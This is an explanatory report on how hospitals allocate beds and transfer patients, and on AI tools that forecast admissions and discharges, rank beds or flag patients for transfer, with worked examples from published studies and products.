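# AI decision support for hospital bed allocation and patient transfers: human review, record errors and safety assurance

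## How hospitals allocate beds and transfer patients, and what AI tools add

Bed allocation means deciding which patient goes to which hospital bed, and when. Interhospital transfer means moving a patient from one acute hospital to another, usually because the first lacks a treatment, a specialist or room. Australian hospitals recorded 11.5 million hospitalisations in 2018–19, which *Markov Decision Process and Approximate Dynamic Programming for a Patient Assignment Scheduling* (2024) converts into about 31,500 bed allocation decisions a day. Ward and bed managers make these decisions at intervals through the day, largely from experience.

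Hospitals now use software to help allocate beds and transfer patients. Some products show the current state of beds and transfers, some forecast how many beds the hospital will need tomorrow, and some propose a bed for a particular patient or an order in which patients should move. All of them get called "AI", including those that do little more than keep a shared to-do list. How much harm a wrong output can do depends on whose decision it informs, so it helps to know first who decides what.

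### From the emergency department to a ward

If a 74-year-old woman arrives in the emergency department with a high fever and diarrhoea, the doctor treating her decides whether she needs to stay, which means judging severity (how ill she is and how fast she might get worse) and choosing a specialty to take charge of her. Finding the bed is formally someone else's job, but in practice the two decisions affect each other. *Effectiveness of clinical criteria in directing patient flow from the emergency department*, a chart review from Queensland, lists bed availability, time of day and staffing levels among the factors that affect how well clinical criteria direct patients to an assessment unit. A model trained on past admissions will therefore reflect some of the hospital's past crowding as well as its clinical judgments.

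Once the doctor asks for a bed, the bed manager decides which patient goes to which bed, using the bed state, a list of which beds are occupied, free, closed or awaiting cleaning. Hospital systems keep this list current largely through admission, discharge and transfer (ADT) messages, which one system sends to others when staff admit, move or discharge a patient. For example, when a clerk records that the patient in bed 12 has gone home, a message goes out and the bed's status changes from occupied to awaiting cleaning. If the clerk records the discharge two hours late, hospital systems show the empty bed as occupied for those two hours.

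This patient needs a staffed bed, meaning an empty bed with the nurses and equipment to use it. Because she has diarrhoea, she also needs a side room until tests rule out an infection she could pass on. Her nurses need to know her kind of illness. She is competing for beds with people coming out of surgery and intensive care.

*Patient Harm and Institutional Avoidability of Out-of-Hours Discharge From Intensive Care* describes how three hospital organisations find ward beds for intensive-care patients, and most of the process also applies to patients admitted through the emergency department. Staff meet every morning to review expected discharges and free beds. The bed manager then allocates beds, taking into account what the meeting reported, staffing levels, and demand from planned surgery and the emergency department. The two wards then agree a time for the transfer, and the sending ward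 mentions any special requirements, such as a side room or a feed pump. Each step depends on the one before. The meeting needs to know what doctors have decided on their ward rounds, and a bed becomes free only when its current occupant leaves, which may mean waiting for take-home medicines. A patient who has been admitted but stays in the emergency department because no ward bed is ready is said to be boarding.

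The Queensland review cites an ethnographic study by Allen, who observed and interviewed 40 nurses in a large British university hospital and called their work "match-making". Nurses and bed managers negotiated over patients' needs and, where necessary, rearranged the organisation to make a bed available. Software that treats the bed state as fixed leaves out this part of the job. The Australian scheduling paper cites a study in which extra resources for bed management and patient assignment cut admitted patients' time in the emergency department by an average of 98 minutes. A hospital considering a software purchase might compare it with spending the same money on bed managers.

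When the ward for a patient's specialty is full, the hospital may place the patient in a ward of another specialty. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* (Linder, Winblad and Isaksson, 2026) calls this "bedspacing" and examines it across 234,325 patients with unplanned admissions to nine Swedish hospitals. Some Chinese hospitals have made it a policy by pooling beds across specialties. *Barriers, Facilitators, and Strategies for Sustaining the Hospital-Wide "One Bed" Model* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 staff at a Shanghai hospital where 11 wards had worked this way for about four years. The head nurse of each pooled ward allocates its beds under written admission rules, mostly to short-stay surgical patients, while the original specialty team remains responsible for treatment. Staff thought patients got beds sooner, but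 they also described patients arriving before the responsible doctors were ready for them, and nurses handling a mix of illnesses that short training could not cover. The study covered only one hospital, and 22 of the 25 interviewees were nurses or head nurses, so doctors might describe the model differently. Even so, these problems are a reason for caution about any tool that scores a bed mainly on whether it is empty.

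### From the first hospital to a second

On her third day an ultrasound scan shows an infected heart valve. The hospital has no heart surgeons, so she has to move to another one, and more people now have a say in the decision. *A Patient Safety Framework for Inter-hospital Transfers* (2021) is consensus guidance from AMC PSO, a patient-safety organisation linked to Harvard's medical institutions. It distinguishes the referring team that asks for the transfer, the accepting team that agrees to it, the transporting team that moves her, and the receiving team that looks after her on arrival. The accepting and receiving doctors may be different people, particularly after a delay.

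Many transfer requests go through a transfer centre, an office that arranges patient moves between hospitals. Arranging transfers without one is laborious. In *Interfacility Patient Transfers During COVID-19 Pandemic*, staff at sending hospitals described spending "half my shift on the phone" and ringing 10 to 12 hospitals for a single patient. They often chose which hospital to ring first based on whom they knew there.

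Much of what staff later know about a transfer comes from the transfer centre's intake form. The Hospitalist, a magazine for doctors who work on hospital wards, recommends that the form record the reason for transfer, a callback name and number, history, test results and scans, the level of care and type of bed, and the plan and timing for transport. It also recommends checking when the specialist or procedure is available, since a patient can otherwise arrive days before anyone can operate. In busier centres, a triage clinician (a doctor or advanced practitioner assigned to these calls) sorts the requests.

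The accepting doctor then agrees to or refuses the transfer, often while managing other clinical duties. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load and Trust in Inter-Hospital Transfers*, based on interviews with 30 clinicians at one academic medical centre, participants described taking acceptance calls this way, with the details they needed missing, repeated or buried. Adding a score or recommendation gives the doctor one more thing to consider during an already busy call.

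In the United States, a patient's condition determines whether she needs an ambulance with basic life support, advanced life support with paramedics, or critical care transport. AMC PSO advises that a clinician from the referring team help arrange the journey, to confirm that the crew can provide the monitoring and equipment she needs. If departure is delayed, the description the accepting doctor agreed to becomes a stale record, one that was right when written but no longer matches the patient. AMC PSO therefore recommends that the referring doctor reassess her after a long delay and tell the receiving team what has changed.

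A case in the same guidance shows that a few missing details can matter. A 78-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, in a community hospital for a foot ulcer, broke her hip there, and an academic centre agreed to take her. On the morning of the transfer she had her insulin, but the ambulance came before breakfast. The transfer note left out the time of her medicines, the foot ulcer and the referring team's contact details. Soon after she arrived, a nurse found her confused and sweating, with low blood sugar. The accepting hospital's record lacked information needed for the next decision, though nothing in it would necessarily have looked wrong.

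Some hospitals also have a command centre, a room or team that uses shared live displays to manage patient movement across a hospital or network. According to The Hospitalist, transfer centres usually sit inside command centres, which also deal with staffing and discharge. *Application of a Human Factors Systems Approach to Healthcare Control Centres* (Paterson, Chari and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 73 papers and found that 71% described a physical room, while the rest described staff in separate places working together electronically. Some command centres can give orders and others only coordinate, so knowing that a hospital has one is not enough to tell who may refuse a recommendation.

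### Why doctors transfer patients

Some transfers have a clear reason, such as the lack of a heart surgeon at the first hospital, but many reasons are less clear-cut. *Decision-Making in the Interhospital Transfer of Medicine Patients* (Yu, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) presents a conceptual model of these decisions, based on seven one-hour focus groups with 39 participants from 13 tertiary hospitals and their affiliates. In the model, people weigh medical necessity, context such as how full each hospital is, and the outcomes they expect for the patient, the clinicians and the organisation. Context played a larger role than earlier work had recognised. The transfer process and the wider health system also constrain these decisions. Focus groups can identify the factors involved and how they are connected, but not how often each one changes a decision.

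In *Identification of Potentially Inappropriate Inter-Hospital Transfer*, Kelly, Harrison and colleagues report that participants worked through five clinical scenarios and discussed relationships between institutions, alternatives to transfer, and dissatisfied patients and families. The project defined a transfer as potentially inappropriate if an alternative would have met the patient's need, if the first hospital could have met it, or if the need was not urgent.

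Nguyen and Mueller, in *Accept or Not*, surveyed 238 hospital doctors in 11 American programmes about what they consider when deciding whether to accept a transfer. Need for specialty care, especially for a procedure, ranked highest, while insurance, COVID-related care and the wishes of patient and family ranked lowest. In the free-text answers, however, some doctors described an "accept all" culture, some said they accepted readily for fear of being sued, and some said they had become stricter because beds were short. Only about half said their institution had formal acceptance criteria.

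Stefanko, Trenga-Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Obligated To Say “Yes”*, interviewed 16 emergency doctors, mostly in Oregon, about patients who were probably dying. Doctors who accepted transfers felt they owed help to smaller hospitals, and feared that one refusal would send the next referral elsewhere. They also doubted that anyone could judge survival over the phone. Family wishes carried great weight in these interviews, unlike in the survey's ranking. The two studies covered very different patients, and doctors bring up things in an hour's interview that a rating scale does not capture.

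The electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital record of a patient's care, usually contains diagnoses, vital signs, test results and the specialty in charge, and the bed state shows capacity. But no standard field exists for reasons such as the wish to keep a hospital's trust, a daughter's insistence or a doctor's doubt about the prognosis. These are recorded only in free text, if someone wrote them down, or in the recording of the call, if there is one. If a model were trained on past acceptances, the training data would include patients who look identical but whose requests ended differently. The model would treat the difference as noise or attribute it to a coded field that happens to correlate with it, such as the identity of the referring hospital.

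Hospitals can record some of the reasons behind transfer decisions. *Identifying Barriers to Interhospital Transfer From an Academic Medical Center* reviewed notes on 6,217 admissions in which triage doctors had used a structured template to record what affected each decision. These decisions concerned the easier kind of transfer, in which less sick patients move out to an affiliated community hospital. A template would presumably be worse at capturing motives such as fear of a lawsuit.

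### Sorting the tools by what they put out

Two products with the same sales description can do quite different things, so it is more useful to compare what each one shows staff.

| Output | What staff receive | Who bears a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Display or tracker | The current position: beds, tasks, waiting times | Patients whose staff trust an out-of-date screen |
| Forecast | Expected demand, discharges or free beds, hours or days ahead | A whole ward or hospital, through its staffing and bed plans |
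| Ranked list of beds | Suitable beds for one patient, best first | That patient, and the ward that takes her |
| Patient priority score | An order in which patients should get a bed or a transfer | Whoever ends up too low in the order |
| Action without prior approval | A request or booking that has already gone out | Depends on the action; nobody looked first |

The best-known display is Command Center, from the equipment maker GE HealthCare, which often hangs in a hospital room also called a command center. GE HealthCare says nearly 500 hospitals and medical facilities use it. The company's *Command Center* page describes it as a modular layer on top of a hospital's existing information systems. The modules are called tiles, and a tile can be very simple. Hospital Pulse, a tile from October 2024, can show today's emergency admissions beside a six-month median, according to GE HealthCare's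 announcement. This comparison is useful but requires only arithmetic, although the company sells the whole package as AI-enabled.

Varghese (2026) notes in *The CARE Framework*, a review of AI command centres, that the "AI" in such a centre may be machine learning, simpler predictive rules, or older coordination technology tied to quicker decisions. Varghese counts 68 of 6,093 American hospitals with a fully operational AI command centre, and roughly 300 worldwide. GE HealthCare's figure is higher because it includes all users of a product, and a hospital can run a few of the product's tiles without meeting Varghese's definition of an AI command centre.

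OPTICA (Optimised Patient Tracking and Intelligent Choices Application), the discharge tool that NHS England offers to English hospitals, mainly tracks tasks, though people may call it AI because of its name. NHS England's *Discharge planning (OPTICA)* page describes it as "real-time tracking and task management". According to NHS England's *New data-led solution reduces delays to patient discharges*, it began at North Tees and Hartlepool NHS Foundation Trust.

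NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2024) describes how OPTICA works. It is a template for hospitals running OPTICA on the NHS Federated Data Platform, the health service's shared data software. OPTICA takes the list of inpatients from the EHR and COVID status from the pathology system. A fixed rule then adds patients to a tracking list if they are recorded as no longer needing a hospital bed or have at least one open discharge task. Hospital staff and council social workers enter the remaining tasks, assign each to a named person, and go through the list together. Tasks entered in OPTICA do not flow back into the EHR, so staff must also enter them there, and the two records can end up different. Unlike OPTICA, another tool on the platform uses AI in the ordinary sense. The Independent reported a pilot at Chelsea and Westminster in which this tool drafts discharge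 summaries from the medical record for professionals to review.

One current forecasting tool is GE HealthCare's CareIntellect for Operations. Pennic (2026), in *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations to Deliver 72-Hour Predictive Inpatient Capacity*, reported its launch on 15 September 2026, with Duke Health and The Queen's Health Systems as first users. Its Pressure Forecast model combines past operating data with live inputs to project capacity shortages up to three days ahead, by unit, service line and campus. Its second model, Estimated Day of Discharge, predicts when each patient will leave and recalculates every hour as results, notes and orders arrive. Beyond forecasting, the product sends prioritised suggestions to charge nurses and unit managers.

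GE HealthCare's earlier research page, *Leveraging AI to predict hospital chaos before it happens*, describes in more detail how the models worked while they were still in development. The pressure model was a time-series neural network that predicted measures such as boarding times, imaging delays and staffing levels, and scored each from 1 to 100, with higher scores meaning more strain. Hospitals could set the weights that combined these into a score for a department or a whole site. A department's score of 90 describes the strain on that department, not any patient's priority. The discharge model used a language model that processed clinical text as well as coded data and favoured recent events when the history was long.

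The new product launched less than three months ago, and there is little evidence for it so far. According to footnotes on GE HealthCare's *CareIntellect for Operations* page, the outcome claims there come from earlier versions of Command Center. The Greek news site ot.gr pointed out that the savings in the launch announcement also came from Command Center users. GE HealthCare has competitors in forecasting, including LeanTaaS, whose iQueue for Inpatient Flow is used by University Health in San Antonio to predict emergency arrivals, discharges and free beds, according to *Predictive flow helps University Health cut length of stay*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a webinar about the hospital's work with the vendor. The hospital's leaders had previously relied on dashboards of the previous day's activity.

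Researchers were working on ways to rank beds for patients before vendors advertised tools that do it. Mathematicians call this the patient-to-room assignment problem, and *Combinatorial and Computational Insights about Patient-to-room Assignment under Consideration of Roommate Compatibility* (2025) traces it to a 2010 formulation that scored how well each room suited a patient's medical needs and wishes. That version assumed the hospital knew every patient's arrival and departure date in advance. Later versions treated length of stay as uncertain, and another system was designed to imitate the choices of professional bed staff. Varghese names TeleTracking and LeanTaaS as commercial platforms that apply AI to bed placement. "Bed placement" could mean a ranked list, a single suggestion or a better map of free beds, so a buyer should find out which one a platform offers.

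Patient priority scores are the most sensitive category, because moving one patient up moves another down. Transfer centres already rank patients by hand. The Hospitalist recommends triage lists of accepted patients who are waiting, with standard ordering rules and a time-stamped column to keep the clinical information current. In Brazil, the state of Minas Gerais has the same ordering problem in its bed-regulation system, across many hospitals. Kelly and colleagues have built a score-like tool that rates transfers from highly inappropriate to highly appropriate, but they designed it for reviewing charts after the event and plan to apply it to 1,800 of them. Using it on live requests would be a different task, because the reviewer of an old chart has information that the doctor on the phone did not.

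Tools that act without prior approval are mostly still proposals. CareIntellect sends its suggestions to people, and OPTICA leaves each task with its owner. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (2026) comes closest to describing such a tool. At regular intervals, its method combines emergency patients' predicted chances of admission and predicted times to a decision into one early request for a number of beds. The researchers compared three versions in simulation. The one that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could be tuned to produce a much steadier stream of requests than the other two, with similar bed idle times and stays in the emergency department. The researchers expect managers to prefer the simplest version, which needs less complex tuning and is easier to explain. A hospital could send the requests automatically or have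 a bed manager approve each one. In both cases a person would still decide which patient goes where, and an error would leave a ward with an empty bed or short of one. Varghese goes further and proposes protocols that would automatically direct patients from poorly resourced hospitals to others with room, under which an error could send a patient to the wrong hospital.

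## Turning hospital records into a bed or transfer recommendation

Software that recommends a bed or a transfer usually needs to forecast how many patients will need a bed in the next few hours and how many beds will become free. It can then match patients to beds, prompt wards to prepare beds early, or search for beds at another hospital. Researchers have mostly worked on these steps separately. One London hospital uses a demand forecast daily, but most methods for assigning beds have run only on past records or in simulation.

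### Forecasting how many patients will need a bed

Most hospitals forecast emergency admissions with a rolling average for each day of the week, which doesn't account for who is currently in the emergency department. King, Farrington and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, used live records at University College London Hospitals to build a forecast that starts with those patients. Earlier researchers had added up patients' individual chances of admission to get an expected number of beds needed. King and colleagues instead calculated the probability of each possible number.

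The probability of needing each possible number of beds is more useful than the expected number. Suppose five patients are in the department, and a model puts their chances of admission at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. These add up to 2.3, the number of beds such a group would need on average. A hospital has to hold a whole number of beds, and the average doesn't show how often two or three would be too few.

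The calculation starts with the first two patients. The chance that doctors admit both is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the chance that they admit neither is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which leaves 0.34 for exactly one. Each of these outcomes then splits in two, because doctors may admit the third patient (0.4) or not (0.6). Repeating this step for the fourth and fifth patients gives the full distribution of the number admitted.

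| Number of beds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group needs exactly this many | 1.3% | 16.0% | 42.7% | 31.9% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Chance that this many is too few | 98.7% | 82.7% | 40.0% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0% |

A bed manager who holds two beds for this group will run short about 40% of the time. Holding three reduces that to about 8%. Whether the third bed is worth holding depends on who else is waiting for it, which the forecast does not cover.

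The multiplication assumes that patients' admissions are independent. In a real department, a single cause can affect all the patients at once. If a cautious senior doctor comes on shift, for example, all five become more likely to be admitted. Shared causes like this make very high and very low totals more common than in the table.

Bed planners also need to know when patients will need beds. Those at the London hospital asked for forecasts covering the next four and eight hours, four times a day, so King and colleagues used survival analysis, a statistical method for modelling the time until an event, to estimate how soon each patient would move to a ward. If a patient has a 0.7 chance of admission, and half of similar admitted patients leave the department within four hours, the patient has a 0.35 chance of needing a bed in that time. The last step adds patients who have not arrived yet,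 using past counts for the time of day, the season, and weekdays or weekends. If an average of one more patient is expected to arrive and need a bed in the same period as the five above, the chance that three beds are too few rises from 8% to about 41%.

The individual probabilities come from XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. King and colleagues trained 12 such models for patients who had been in the department for different lengths of time, because the record grows during a visit. Age, means of arrival and previous admissions matter most at first. Later the models rely more on test results, requests for a specialist's opinion and where in the department the patient is. The amount of information staff have recorded is also informative, since patients in the resuscitation area have many observations and those in the waiting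 room may have none. Late entries can therefore distort the forecast.

King and colleagues measured how well each model separates admitted patients from those sent home, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher probability of admission than a randomly chosen patient who was sent home. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.82 and 0.90.

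For counting beds, though, a high AUROC is not enough, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a model halved all five probabilities in the example, its AUROC would not change, but the expected number of beds would drop from 2.3 to 1.15. The researchers therefore tuned their models on log loss, which penalises inaccurate probabilities. They also checked calibration, such as whether the hospital admitted about 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of admission. Calibration was good except for the few patients still in the department after eight hours. A hospital buying a forecast of bed numbers should ask for calibration results as well as an AUROC.

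In a test on 97 days of past data, the forecast of admissions in the eight hours from 4 p.m. was off by 4.0 on average, compared with 6.5 for the rolling average the hospital had used. The forecast tended to be slightly too low. With models trained and tested on data from the pandemic, its advantage over the rolling average was much smaller, with average errors of 4.2 and 4.9. The hospital then opened a same-day emergency care service to avoid unnecessary admissions, and the researchers had to retrain the models on data from after the change. Someone needs to maintain a forecast like this for as long as the hospital uses it.

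The system emails its forecasts to the bed planners, who use them in their work, and researchers have also tested it on old records. King and colleagues say its benefits are hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the hospital. The first version did not predict which specialty patients would need, but later work by the team broke the forecasts down by department, according to Computer Weekly.

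### Forecasting how many beds will come free

Discharge forecasts can be for single patients or for a whole hospital. GE HealthCare's discharge model predicts when each patient will leave. NHS England's similar project, PLOS ("predicting length of stay"), groups inpatients by whether they are expected to leave within 24 hours, 48 hours, 72 hours or five days, or later. NHS England's data scientists are developing it with one hospital trust and aimed to have a first working version around April 2026. They have not published accuracy results on the project's page.

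NHS England says staff should not use the tool to decide whether a patient should leave hospital. This restriction is sensible because past discharge times include waits for medicines, transport and social care, so a model trained on them predicts when the hospital usually discharges similar patients. A patient may be well enough to leave two days earlier, or may have an unusual problem that makes the usual date unsafe.

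A hospital could predict total discharges by adding up each patient's probability of discharge, as it can for admissions. Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems*, decided against this, partly because earlier research had found that such totals can be biased. Small errors cancel out if some are too high and others too low, but they add up if they are all in the same direction. If a model overestimates the chance of discharge by two percentage points for each of 300 patients, the total will overstate the number of beds freed by six on average. King and colleagues' admission totals were quite close to the actual numbers, so adding up probabilities can work, but a hospital should check the totals as well as the individual predictions.

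Acosta-Perez and colleagues instead predicted the total directly. They used data on 174,799 discharges between 2017 and 2023 from two hospitals in the US Midwest, one with 505 beds and one with 56. The inputs describe the hospital rather than individual patients: the time and date, recent discharges and transfers, the number of active discharge orders, and the number of patients grouped by how long they had been in bed.

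In an average four-hour period, about 21 patients left the large hospital and about six left the small one. The best model's forecasts were off by 2.8 and 1.4 patients, respectively. The small hospital discharged only 1.4 patients in an average hour, and the error was 0.7, so an hourly forecast there would not be much help. Giving each hospital's model the other's data made no significant difference. At the large hospital, linear regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees.

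Accuracy also fell as the researchers forecast further ahead. They predicted discharges between noon and 4 p.m., making forecasts at various times from that morning up to noon. The average error was 11% at noon and 16% at 8 a.m. for the large hospital, and 24% and 35% for the small one. This may be partly because doctors have not yet written many of the day's discharge orders by 8 a.m.

Staff often keep general beds empty for patients who will come out of surgery or intensive care later in the day, while patients in the emergency department wait. The researchers intended the forecast to help bed managers release some of these beds in the morning if they could rely on enough discharges that afternoon. The study tested the forecast on past data, but did not test whether bed managers would act on it or whether patients would wait less. It also left out nights, intensive care and children's wards.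 A bed manager also cannot tell from a forecast of 21 discharges whether any of the beds will be a side room on a medical ward.

### Matching a patient to a bed

Software that suggests a particular bed needs rules about which beds suit which patients. Programmers usually divide these rules into hard constraints, which a placement must not break, and soft penalties, which are points against a placement that is allowed but not ideal. For example, one patient per bed is a hard constraint, while a ward of the wrong specialty might carry a soft penalty. The software then searches for the placement with the fewest points.

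When a hospital is full, it may be impossible to satisfy even the hard constraints. OptaPlanner's *Hospital bed planning*, an example problem for open-source planning software, therefore gives hard constraints weights too. The penalty per night is 1,000 points for putting two patients in the same bed, 100 for breaking a department's age limit, and 50 for breaking a room's rule on men and women. With these weights, the software would put a man in a women's room for 19 nights (950 points) to avoid putting two patients in one bed for one night. Whoever sets the weights is making decisions about patients' dignity and safety, so a hospital should know the weights in any product it buys.

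OptaPlanner's example also treats every arrival and departure date as known. Staff usually don't know who will arrive next, and Kettering General Hospital, in England, tried to build a tool for that situation. The AI company Faculty developed the prototype in a 14-week project funded by the NHS AI Lab. The Accelerated Capability Environment, the Home Office unit that brought in Faculty, reports in *Using AI to improve patient bed allocation decisions in hospital* that staff have to consider oxygen supply and the patient's sex as well as specialty and isolation. The prototype shows a ranked list of beds with explanations, and staff make the final choice.

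NHS England's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI* describes how developers used five years of admission records and one to two years of data on patient movements to build a virtual hospital and a Bayesian forecast of how many patients with particular characteristics would arrive. Names and other identifiers in the data had been replaced by codes. The developers then compared ways of choosing a bed. One was greedy allocation, which gives each patient the best bed free at the time. HTN (2021), a health technology news site, reported that Faculty's data scientist demonstrated this method with a four-bed hospital that had one surgical ward and one medical ward, each of which could take patients of a particular sex.

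Greedy allocation is quick, but it can lead to an avoidable move later. Suppose a hospital has two free beds, a side room on a medical ward and a bed in a shared bay on a surgical ward. A woman with heart failure arrives. She belongs on a medical ward but does not need a side room, so the side room scores 0 penalty points and the surgical bed scores 5. Greedy allocation gives her the side room. If a patient with infectious diarrhoea then needs that room, staff have to move the woman to the surgical bed, which adds the same 5 penalty points plus, say, 10 for the move.

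The best choice now depends on how likely that second patient is. If the chance is 60%, the side room has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 15 = 9 points, so the surgical bed is better at 5. If the chance is 20%, the side room's expected penalty is 3 points, and greedy allocation was right. The two beds are equal at a chance of one in three. The quality of a look-ahead tool's recommendations therefore depends on how accurately it forecasts arrivals and on somebody's judgment that a move should count for 10 points rather than 2 or 50.

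A real hospital has too many possible futures to list in this way, so the Kettering developers used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples them. The search treats each suitable free bed as a branch. From each branch, it simulates random arrivals over the following hours or days, finds beds for those patients, and scores the result. It repeats this many times, running more simulations from the branches that have scored well so far, and recommends the bed with the best average score. The developers also considered reinforcement learning but did not have time to build it.

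NHS England published the prototype's code for other hospitals to experiment with. Accelerated Capability Environment says the prototype reduces bed moves "by considering patients now and in the future", but the screen that Kettering's staff tried used greedy allocation, which did not account for the future when choosing a bed. The screen used this method because the tree search needed much more computing power and greedy suggestions were easier to explain. Neither organisation gives a measured reduction in moves.

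The prototype was some way from ready for use in a working hospital. It covered only some wards, and the developers postponed work on multiple admissions, transfers and discharges and on connecting it to the hospital's live systems. They found that Kettering had no central source of information on patient flow. A member of the bed management team told NHS England that they regularly hear "a bed is a bed" but know this is untrue.

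### Requesting beds before the decision to admit

A patient may wait hours for a bed even when a suitable one is empty, because staff must first find a care team and arrange the move. Emergency departments usually start arranging this only after doctors decide to admit the patient. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions*, from July 2026, examines what would happen if departments sent early requests every hour instead.

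The researchers set this up as a Markov decision process, a model in which each decision depends on the current state and affects the next one. The state records how many patients of each type are awaiting a decision, how many are boarding or how many prepared beds are standing empty, and how many beds staff are preparing. The decision is how many more beds to request, written *a*. Each hour then has a cost:

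*cost = a² + c_b × (patients boarding) + c_e × (prepared beds standing empty)*

Managers set *c_b* and *c_e* according to how serious they consider each problem. The squared term discourages sudden large requests. Requesting four beds at once adds a penalty of 16, while requesting one an hour for four hours adds 4 in total. The aim is to keep the total penalty low over time, with penalties in the distant future counting for less.

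Even a simplified version of this problem has too many states to solve exactly for a medium-sized department, so the researchers developed three approximations. The easiest to follow is the newsvendor policy, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. If we ignore the squared term for now, the rule is to request a number of beds that has at least a *c_b* / (*c_b* + *c_e*) chance of being enough.

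For the five patients above, suppose managers consider an hour of boarding four times as bad as an hour with an empty bed, so *c_b* is 4 and *c_e* is 1. The target is then 4/5, or 80%. Two beds are enough 60% of the time and three are enough 92% of the time, so the rule requests three. If managers consider the two equally bad, the target is 50% and two beds are enough. When the squared term is included, the policy never requests more than *c_b*/2 beds at once, which limits it to two beds in the first case. Managers therefore need to consider the size of these numbers as well as their ratio.

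One of the other two policies uses a formula from a simpler problem to estimate future costs. The other uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network in a simulated hospital. For the final tests, the researchers converted both policies into decision trees with 150 to 300 nodes, partly so people could see the logic behind a request.

They then simulated a large emergency department in North Carolina, using its 2019 records. For comparison, they included current practice, a simple rule of requesting one bed per expected admission, and an extreme rule of requesting a bed for everyone in the department. Times below are averages in minutes.

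| Policy | Stay in the emergency department | Boarding | Prepared bed standing empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 407 | 248 | 0 |
| Expected number of admissions | 349 | 96 | 35 |
| A bed for every patient | 342 | 77 | 357 |
| The three new policies, across their settings | 342 to 381 | 77 to 179 | 95 to 1 |

The new policies cut boarding by about 30–70% and the average stay for all emergency patients by 6–15%, depending on how the researchers set the costs. But the simple rule, which only adds up probabilities, achieved most of the possible improvement. It has no setting, though, that managers can adjust when empty beds become a bigger problem than boarding. The newsvendor policy generally gave the best balance between boarding and empty beds, although the differences were not always statistically significant.

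The time savings come from preparing beds while doctors are still examining patients. Requesting a bed early does not free one, so a hospital where patients board mainly because every ward is full would presumably gain less than one where arranging the move is slow. The cost formula also assigns the same loss to an empty bed at all times, even when a patient in intensive care is waiting for it.

The method also assumes that any admitted patient can use any requested bed, the assumption the Kettering bed manager objected to. The researchers tested this by simulating a hospital where only 70% of admitted patients could use interchangeable beds, and the average stay still fell by 4–14%. However, in the hospital system they worked with, the share of emergency admissions that went to general medicine ranged from 70% at one large hospital to 16% at an academic hospital with many specialist units,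 and they did not simulate a hospital at the lower end of that range.

The researchers also simulated a six-week surge in arrivals, and the policies still did much better than current practice. They assumed that the hospital would increase its beds from 337 to 400 five days after the surge began, which not every hospital could do. They have not tried any of the policies in a working hospital, and they call for controlled studies in practice.

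### Choosing patients and hospitals for transfer

Large hospitals sometimes transfer patients to smaller ones to free beds for people who need specialist care. Staff can spend hours reading records to find patients who are well enough to go. The Wisconsin Hospital Association's *The Right Patient, The Right Place* describes a model that Mayo Clinic Health System built to help emergency doctors find patients who could move to critical access hospitals, a US category of small rural hospital.

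The developers trained the model on nearly 40,000 past patient encounters. Staff had transferred the patient in about 30% of them. The model scored an AUROC of 0.93 on test data, which means that when it compares a patient whom staff transferred with one whom they kept, it ranks the transferred patient higher 93% of the time.

A tool with an AUROC of 0.93 can still make many wrong suggestions. For example, it could flag 85% of the patients whom staff transferred and wrongly flag 15% of those they kept. If staff transferred 300 of 1,000 patients and kept the other 700, the tool would flag 255 of those transferred and 105 of those kept. Nearly a third of the flagged patients would be ones staff had kept. A different cut-off would change these numbers, so a hospital needs to know where the developers set it and which patients a doctor then reviews.

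The model predicts what staff did in the past, and its agreement with those decisions does not measure how patients fared afterwards. Past decisions may reflect a shortage of ambulances as well as the patient's condition. The tool uses a method called SHAP to show which vital signs, test results or demographic details raised or lowered a score. This can help a doctor spot a strange reason for a suggestion, but it does not show whether the journey is safe.

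Emergency doctors at selected sites are piloting the tool. Early on, it sometimes flagged patients who did not need a bed because they were well enough to go home within a few hours. The developers are adding triage scores to filter out these patients. The association says the tool significantly reduces chart review and treats demographic groups equitably, but it gives no figures for either claim.

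The Mayo model handles one patient at a time. During a surge, a regional authority may first need to know how many patients to move and between which hospitals. Ontario moved more than 3,000 patients between hospitals in the first three waves of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Sarhangian, Chan and colleagues in *Optimizing Inter-facility Patient Transfer Decisions During a Pandemic*. Some hospitals were very full while others had plenty of room.

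The same group's later paper, *Optimizing Interhospital Patient Transfer Decisions*, treats the hospitals as a network of queues. Patients arrive at random, stay for varying times, and move between intensive care and ordinary wards or between hospitals. To find a good transfer policy, the researchers replaced these random movements with steady average flows, called a fluid approximation. Suppose a 100-bed hospital has 90 patients, and each day 12 arrive and 10 leave. It will reach 95% occupancy in two and a half days, but transferring two patients a day from the start would keep it at 90%. A computer can use the same method to schedule transfers among many hospitals.

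The researchers fitted the model to data from 17 Ontario hospitals. Compared with making no transfers, their policy reduced the expected number of patient-days above 95% occupancy by up to 48.4% on wards and 26.4% in intensive care. It also did better than the transfers Ontario had made, which aimed mainly to share COVID patients evenly. Pursuing that aim alone could make overcrowding worse, since a hospital with few COVID patients may be full of other patients. When the researchers optimised for both aims, overcrowding fell substantially and COVID patients were shared almost as evenly. Each additional transfer helped less than the one before, so relatively few transfers could achieve most of the benefit.

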